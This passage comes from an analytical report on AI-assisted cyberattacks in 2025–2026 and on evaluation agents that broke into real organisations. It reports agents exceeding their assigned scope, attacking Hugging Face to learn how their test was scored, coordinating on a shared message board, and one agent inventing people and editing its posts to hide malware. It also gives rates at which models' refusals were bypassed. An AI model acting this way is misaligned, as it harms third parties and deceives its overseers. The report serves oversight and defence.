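Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file fingerprints. Without them, other companies could neither check its account nor look for the same intruders. Some critics also doubted the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic stood to gain from a story about a highly capable model and an alert security team, but it also had to admit that attackers had got past its safeguards with a simple lie, which makes the misuse itself easy to believe. The percentage depends on how Anthropic counted, and an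 outside investigator would need the logs to check it.

### The Mexican water utility

The public evidence is better for the January 2026 intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, because two security companies examined the attacker's own material. Gambit Security recovered it while investigating a campaign against several Mexican government bodies, and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to study the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

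The intruder used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. One script Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and combined 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Claude kept revising it as parts failed.

The intruder had already got into the utility's office network and asked Claude to gather general information about it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to industrial equipment, recognised what it was for and recommended it as a target. As far as Dragos could tell, nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, but the intruder had asked it to search the network and let it act on what it found.

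Claude then read the maker's documentation and put together a list of likely passwords, some factory defaults and others based on the utility itself. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control systems by another route. The wider campaign still did serious harm, because the attacker stole a vast amount of government data and civilian records.

Dragos thinks Claude compressed days or weeks of programming into hours. It also thinks mapping the network by hand would have taken considerably longer, but it had no intruder working without AI to compare against. More importantly, somebody with no apparent knowledge of industrial systems ended up attacking one. This agrees with the Booz Allen tests, in which models recognised equipment without any engineering documents. A curious intruder might still have noticed the same server without help.

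A password that Claude couldn't guess was enough protection in this case. Dragos, which sells tools that monitor industrial networks, still concludes that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough without monitoring. Its other conclusions are more persuasive because they go against its commercial interest. It has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it found that current models add no new industrial attack techniques.

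### The Siemens warning and the summer's water attacks

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It describes the activity against these widely used controllers as "reconnaissance and capability development". The attackers searched for controllers left exposed to the internet and used AI to write scripts from public information about the devices. They disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

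The attackers logged in to controllers that had factory settings or very weak protection, then read and changed data in their memory. The agencies think the changes may have been tests or preparation for a later attack. The devices under threat include the controllers that run safety systems.

However, the main text of the advisory names no victim and describes no damage. It says harms such as broken equipment and injured workers "could" result. According to the engineering consultancy 1898 & Co.'s *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers*, the agencies also name no new flaw in the devices, so the news is what attackers can now do with old weaknesses.

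The agencies state that AI "dramatically" reduces the skill and time an attacker needs, but give no measurements. They also don't explain in their technical section how they know that AI wrote the scripts. Recovered conversations or a provider's logs would be strong evidence, much stronger than a guess from the style of the code. The claim about skill is still plausible for this kind of work. Forescout's researchers had to guide Claude constantly when they adapted an exploit to a new controller, but writing a script that uses a public software library to read a badly protected device is far easier.

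Some accounts of the advisory claimed more than the agencies did. Smart Industry reported a completed break-in in its headline, *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. An entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, states that the hacking "has already resulted in harm or disruption". The OECD labels this text as AI-generated. By contrast, George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI reported in *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* that the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

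The agencies had good reason to sound urgent. Disconnecting a controller from the internet costs little compared with repairing a plant, so a warning can be worth issuing even if most of the feared attacks never happen. But the urgent tone also makes it easy to misread the advisory as a report of damage already done.

The confusion was also understandable because somebody was attacking American water systems that summer. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers affected the water pressure in some towns and that officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. The attacks involved the kind of device that the advisory covers. Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant around the time these attacks began. The plant shut down for four days, without affecting the wider electricity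 supply. A specialist at the security firm Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group carried out both the American and British attacks.

None of this is evidence that the attackers used AI. The experts Sabin interviewed explained what AI does for attackers in general, and the only specific link was the type of controller. As of late August, the case with the clearest effects on a public service also had the least evidence of AI. A controller receives the same commands whether a person or a model wrote the script, but investigators could still find evidence of AI if they seize the attackers' computers.

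The attackers didn't need AI. The 2023 campaign that hit Aliquippa relied on factory-set passwords, and Tom's Hardware's *US cybersecurity agency issues an urgent alert* reports that Iranian attacks on American controllers were causing downtime and financial losses earlier in 2026. But they may well have used it. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of published reports, lists as confirmed an October 2024 case in which CyberAv3ngers, the Iranian group behind the Aliquippa attack, used ChatGPT to research PLCs.

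A claim about French supermarkets has a similar gap. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used a Chinese model in cyberattacks that knocked out the shops' refrigeration. Bessent was arguing that Chinese models are dangerous, and he offered no evidence of the model's role in the attacks. Chinese state media denied the claim. If evidence appears, the case would be important because it would connect AI with a physical effect on the food supply.

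### Google's first attack "without a human"

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a program that the group found on an attacker's server open to the internet and called exploit_agent. The program connects several AI agents to multiple language models. When the maker of a popular web application releases a security fix, exploit_agent compares the old code with the new, works out what the flaw was, and writes and runs an exploit for it.

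Google announced that threat actors had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's writers, made a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying this was the first case Google itself had identified of an attacker automating finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. Another attacker may have done the same earlier without leaving a server exposed.

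Google had already announced a different first in May, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, which described a zero-day exploit that the company believed somebody had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thought it might have prevented that. Exploit_agent is more automated, but its targets are easier because the makers have already fixed the flaws and only users who haven't installed the fix are vulnerable.

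"Without a human" refers to the steps between a published fix and an attempted break-in. Somebody still had to set up the program, connect the models and supply the keys for paid access to them. A Russian-language comment in one file tells the user to enter the keys there, not in the chat. Another comment, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, calls the project a "pilot". The server also held scripts for later stages, such as exploring a victim's network and guessing passwords, but it isn't clear that the AI ran them without help.

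Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described an attack that AI had run with no human involved at any stage. That claim is much broader than the sentence he quotes from Google, and it is hard to reconcile with Google's own forecast. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which would mean between February and May 2027.

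The server contained stolen data, and the information about victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, so exploit_agent was more than an experiment. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not explicitly connect the stolen data to an exploit that the program had written. The attacker could have got some of it by guessing passwords. Google also published no verified list of victims and no number of successful intrusions, according to Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent*. Without those, nobody outside Google can tell how often the program succeeds.

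The program's success rate matters because AI also produces a lot of code that doesn't work. The makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits then appeared online. Most failed and were probably written by AI. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Attackers' use of AI may explain part of this rise, but a monthly total doesn't show which attackers used it.

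Coverage of a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, shows how a cautious finding can become a firm one. Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates*, citing the monitoring firm GreyNoise, reports that an attacker took over more than 440 servers in 48 countries and gained control of the whole network at twelve victims. It adds that the attacker "probably" used AI to design and test the exploits, whereas Information Age treats the use of AI as established. Both accounts report real damage, and only the AI's role in it is uncertain.

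Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a short announcement, follows its warning with an advertisement for the company's own AI security products. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, is more restrained in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, where he explains that attackers mostly target known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale. That would still be a problem for a utility that takes months to install a fix on its office systems. This applies less to its controllers, because exploit_agent worked on web application code, and controller software is often closed and harder to compare.

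### The FBI alert on ARTEX

ARTEX is a free hacking tool that a Chinese developer released in July 2026, officially for companies that want to test their own security. The user types a goal in plain language, and a group of AI agents turns it into commands and runs them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The developer took it offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

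On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists energy, health care, finance and telecommunications among the sectors they targeted. The evidence that AI did some of the work is unusually direct, because ARTEX consists of AI agents and investigators have examined copies that attackers were running. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems separately recorded ARTEX agents in October and early November.

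What the attackers achieved is less clear than whether they used AI. In the best-known case, attackers compromised a backup service from the American company ConnectWise and used it to target the service's customers. Infosecurity Magazine says this enabled access to more than 2,250 customer systems. But Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* quotes the FBI as referring to "attempted authentication", meaning that the attackers tried to log in. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* adds that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers. Counting every attempt as a success would therefore overstate the known break-ins about fourteenfold.

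Reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ in a similar way. According to iAfrica, the security company CrowdStrike found that the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, reports about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The figures may differ because one organisation can have many computers that count as targets, or because the two accounts define a breach differently. Until someone reconciles them, "at least nine" is the safer figure for organisations.

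Two South Korean cases have more definite consequences. In one, a Chinese-speaking attacker who combined ARTEX with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at three banks. In the other, police arrested seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX.

The FBI also said that in some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. This figure describes the fast cases, and defenders would need the median to know how much time they usually have. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, so a company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing an intrusion, but it may not have long to respond.

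The bureau's statement that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks describes what the tool makes possible. Some of its known users are experienced espionage groups, which probably benefit mainly from being able to attack more organisations at once. Showing that ARTEX has made novices more capable would require knowing what its less skilled users could do before they had it.

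Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November. This number can't be used to count attackers or victims, because some panels may belong to legitimate testers and one panel can serve many attacks. The FBI gave no total for organisations breached, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*. The published cases involve stolen data and access. Energy companies are among the listed targets, but none of the cases includes a power cut or a damaged plant.

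### What incident counts measure

By 17 November 2026, the ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* had listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credible evidence suggested they had. It's unclear who runs the ledger, so it is more useful for finding the underlying reports than as a source of statistics. Its compilers say they will have missed some cases and got others wrong. They count attacks by malicious attackers, so the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents is a separate subject.

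The ledger has 5 cases from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 200 cases, two and a half times as many as 2025. AI also carried out part of the attack itself more often, in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. In the others it only assisted a person, and many of those were frauds that used a cloned voice or a fake video.

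Published cases can increase because of more attacks, better detection or more interest in the subject. Suppose attackers used AI in 1,000 operations in each of two years, and investigators recognised and published 8% of them in the first year and 20% in the second. Published cases would rise from 80 to 200 even though attackers used AI no more often. The real increase in AI use is probably substantial, because ARTEX and similar tools did not exist two years ago, but we cannot measure it by counting published cases.

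Public reports probably leave out several kinds of attack. AI providers can report only the misuse they can see, which excludes misuse of open-weight models on attackers' own machines. That could be a large gap, since the FBI found that Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, were the most common on attackers' copies of ARTEX. Quiet intruders are also harder to find than noisy ones, so the known cases may make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than they are. Victims often prefer not to publish anything about an attack.

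Other pressures inflate the count. A security company gets more attention for an AI attack than for an ordinary one, and criminals may boast about tools they barely used. The ledger therefore grades its evidence, with 146 cases rated as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. "Strong" means that a credible investigator inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases, so readers have to trust a single organisation for most of them.

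The meaning of "AI attack" is changing too. Cybersecurity Dive quotes one view that defenders can now assume every attacker uses AI in some way. If so, a count of attacks that involve AI in any way will soon be nearly the same as a count of all attacks. A more useful count would include only attacks in which AI did something the attacker could not have done without it, but hardly any reports contain the evidence needed to identify them.

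The FBI's complaint centre provides a second count, mainly of fraud. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the centre received more than a million complaints in 2025, of which 22,364 were linked to AI. Those complaints involved losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Victims can mention AI only if they noticed it, so the true share is probably higher. Neither figure has much bearing on attacks on power or water systems.

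Percentage increases reported without a starting number are the least informative figures. The OECD database entry *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026) repeats a security company's claim that AI-enabled cybercrime surged by 1,500%. That could be a rise from 2 cases to 32 or from 20,000 to 320,000.

The table below counts only damage that investigators or officials have reported, and leaves out what attackers attempted or might have done.

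| Case | Who saw the AI at work | AI's role | Target | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Anthropic, as model provider | 80–90% of the operation, by Anthropic's estimate | About 30 companies and government agencies | Some successful intrusions for espionage |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Gambit and Dragos, from recovered material | Wrote and ran the tools; picked out the industrial interface | Office network, then a link to the control systems | Compromised office network; no sign of a breach of the control systems |
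| Siemens S7 controllers, August 2026 | US agencies, which don't explain their evidence | Wrote scripts | Exposed controllers in several sectors | None in the advisory's main text |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Nobody, as of late August | No evidence of any | Controllers at local water systems | Altered water pressure and precautionary boil-water notices |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Google, from the attacker's server | Found fixed flaws, then wrote and ran exploits | Web applications, with an interest in French sites | Stolen data, though not clearly through the AI's exploits |
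| ARTEX, since August 2026 | FBI, security companies and Amazon's decoy systems | Carried out several stages of intrusions | Many sectors, including energy and health care | At least 162 compromised ConnectWise customers; data on about 67,000 people in South Korea, and 8.2 million records in a separate case |

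## What AI agents did to real systems during tests

In 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests for OpenAI and Anthropic broke into several real organisations, although nobody had asked them to. Agents in an AISI test tried something similar. These cases are useful evidence because the targets were real companies with real staff, unlike those in a cyber range, and because the testers had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which investigators of a criminal attack rarely get.

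### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into the company's internal servers. The company did not know whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI traced them to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test on which OpenAI later compared Sol and Astra. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that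 about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, although OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected logins for its databases, cloud services and internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, though they also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or software packages that its users download.

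GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on other companies' services. The agents gained administrative control of an OpenAI research cluster, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to identify important security alerts. The agents first ran commands on its servers on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was on Monday 13 July, so they had about two days inside a defended target. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the agents' logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and estimates that the analysis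 took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the breach public.

Both companies' early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text, but expected the scoring program to reject it if they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

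The later explanation is more credible because Hugging Face had to infer the motive from outside. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but the investigators would have noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### The cases at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs involved break-ins at three organisations. In September the company added a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

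AISI discovered its case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test, on the live internet.

| Test | What the agents reached | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face's internal servers and one of OpenAI's own clusters | Five datasets opened; some private test data made public |
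| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's live systems, including a database with several hundred rows of data | Logins taken |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran a malicious software package | A security company's logins stolen and used |
| Anthropic, internal research model | One company's web application | Break-in, which the agent ended after concluding that the target was real |
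| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | One outside system | Unauthorised access |
| AISI, mostly Claude Mythos 5 | An open-source project's maintainers and other members of the public | No harm found; a maintainer refused the malicious code |

The three break-ins that Anthropic described in July took little skill, since Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic faults. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed them. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complains that the earliest of these cases went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's systems would ever have caught it. The January case went unnoticed for at least six months.

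In the most serious AISI run, an agent mistook a public software project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code and invented several people to vouch for the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A suspicious member of the public ran some of the agent's code, but inside an isolated environment. The episode lasted about 34 hours, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces AISI's timeline of it.

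### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The test scores in earlier sections measure capability, because the testers told the agents to attack. They don't measure tendency, which is how often an agent attacks something when nobody has told it to. A more capable model can have a weaker tendency. OpenAI built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put simulated security systems within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, attacked them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra, a much better hacker, never did.

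Astra's result of zero is encouraging, but a model that takes the bait 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never taking it in 100 tests. A model might also behave better because it recognises the bait as a test. The Socket article cited earlier for Irregular's results has a headline about Astra attempting supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers in testing, so the good behaviour may not carry over to other situations.

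Even a rare tendency matters when a company runs many agents at once. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the experiments that led to the breach. Among 20,000 agents, a one-in-a-thousand tendency would produce about 20 attempts, and one attempt can draw in other agents. A single agent started the main message board by asking for help. At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

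Those 533 were not typical, because most agents that found the board had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. Even so, other agents seem to have influenced them strongly. One agent held back because Hugging Face was not its assigned target, then went ahead after another posted "GO", though others read the board and declined to take part. Tendencies measured on isolated agents may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave in a group.

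Several of the cases involved impossible tasks. ExploitGym included 198 tasks, about a fifth of the set, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also exceeded their permitted limits in runs with correct instructions. Training probably contributed to this behavior at OpenAI. During one training run behind the research model, agents increasingly probed their environment for ways to cheat and were rewarded for it.

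Mythos 5 is the hardest case to explain. Anthropic had wrongly told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access. In its reasoning, the model wrote that publishing the malicious package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that everything was a simulation. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as intended). But a false statement about internet access can't explain AISI's results, because AISI gave its agents access on purpose. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In its September reassessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not shown that "misalignment of this severity was present".

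AISI found unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 with the other five models. The Mythos 5 runs were not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. The 9 in 43 figure therefore can't be taken as the model's general rate of misbehaviour.

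The Hugging Face breach is by far the most informative case on capability. The agents found and exploited zero-days in a real company's systems without having the source code. Together they also reached some milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Most of the tests described earlier score one agent at a time, so they may understate what an attacker with hundreds of agents could do. Anthropic's cases add little evidence about capability, because guessing a password doesn't require an advanced model.

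### How much the cases say about ordinary use

Every tester had switched off some of the safeguards used on customers' models. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given open internet access and no classifiers. Those conditions help explain how the agents were able to attack, but not why an agent told to attack three named machines started deceiving strangers.

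After AISI had published some of its prompts, security researcher Bruce Schneier judged the behaviour "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, although it broke no explicit prohibition.

Safeguards probably make a large difference. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. Both are companies' claims about their own products, and neither applies to an open-weight model whose user has removed the safeguards.

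AI agents may also hack systems unasked outside tests. Inside AI Policy mentions media reports of an agent in Australia whose user, an ordinary customer, wanted a place in an early gym class. The agent reportedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else's reservation, though the user had not asked for a hack. The harm was trivial, and the account is second-hand.

The damage was small partly because the agents had limited goals. They had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters and used it to look for clues about a test, while a criminal might have destroyed data or demanded a ransom. People and software also stopped some attempts. For example, the software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, and a maintainer rejected the code from AISI's test.

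None of the published accounts describes an agent reaching industrial equipment, but one could conceivably do so by accident. When Anthropic's research model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 real ones. A scan like that could disturb an exposed controller and interrupt a service.

### Running these tests safely

The simplest change is to keep hacking tests off the internet. AISI had allowed access because a human attacker would have it, and now requires testers to justify it each time. The loss of realism may be tolerable, since GPT-6 Astra later solved Zero Energy without internet access. Testers also have to check that the isolation works, including on contractors' machines. Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, each misunderstood what the other had set up.

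Agents also need a written scope that lists which systems they may attack and forbids contact with outsiders. Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Schneier agrees that better prompts could prevent particular mistakes, but thinks no wording can cover every case because so much depends on context that the models miss.

Testers can reduce the pressure to cheat by checking that each task has a solution and by giving credit to agents that correctly report when a task is impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in such cases. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a task deliberately misconfigured to have no legitimate solution.

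A person or program should watch each test as it runs and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 80 more actions in that time. OpenAI wants to eventually make shutdown automatic in severe cases, which would work better against attacks this fast.

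Schneier called AISI's lessons "good" and was harsher about the companies, especially OpenAI. He also thinks testing has to continue, because attackers will use these models whether or not anyone has tested them. Pausing tests is still reasonable while testers fix problems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own cyber tests. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the changes the company had made.

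Quick disclosure helps the victims first, since they may not know that anyone has broken in. AISI published its account a week after discovering the problem. METR wants independent investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, so a shorter first report would still be useful.

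Schneier has also asked why OpenAI does not face charges under American computer crime law, and compared the breach to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. The threat of charges might make companies more careful, but it could also discourage searches like the one that uncovered Anthropic's cases. The victims Anthropic reached did not know about the break-ins until the company told them.

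## From capability to expected damage

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had enough access to do much more harm than they did. A model's high test score leads to harm only if someone who wants to do harm can get hold of the model, the target's defences fail, and the intrusion stops or damages something people depend on.

### How long the strongest models stay out of reach

The best hacking models have so far been closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model through a service the developer controls. Anyone who wants the same skill without supervision has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI estimated the wait by testing two Chinese open-weight models and looking for earlier closed models that had done about as well.

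| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Less than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

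AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the single-skill results more because it has many of those tasks and only a few ranges. A model that stalls partway through a range may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. That index combines different tests from AISI's, so this is not evidence that the gap has widened.

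AISI matched GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models that all predate the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat that jump. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release at the start of September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027.

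Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, partly narrowed the gap. AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which published the joint assessment a week after the launch. In these tests, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. With one success in ten, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

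K3 was weaker at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it failed to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average. These results suggest K3 would be more useful against a neglected network than against up-to-date software.

For an attacker, the gap between K3 and the American models is smaller than the scores suggest. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer gets less help from those models than they gave in the tests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, which a criminal can ignore.

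Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 12 attempts with Opus, 22 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. The low price helps only if some attempts can succeed, and V4-Pro did not get as far as the other models.

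### What safeguards and restricted release can delay

In OpenAI's own test of its models, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around refusals, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About a fifth as many requests therefore got through with Astra. The test used tricks OpenAI already knew about, so the refusal rates may not hold for new ones.

An attacker who tried ten unrelated tricks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attacker's odds are probably worse, because similar tricks tend to fail for the same reason, and OpenAI can notice an account that keeps trying and make the model refuse more of its requests. A long attack also needs the model's help many times, so one success may not be enough.

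None of this stops someone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model. AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse. They may not need to, since AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given.

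Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because it did not think safeguards would be enough. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

The first open-weight model that Anthropic's researchers put in this class came sooner. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in late September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, so their comparison with Claude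 calls for some caution. But they also cite CAISI, which had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. According to the researchers, keeping Mythos Preview restricted gave defenders a lead of about five months.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers, and it admits that its checks will sometimes stop legitimate security work. Governments can also cut off access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the United States required Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

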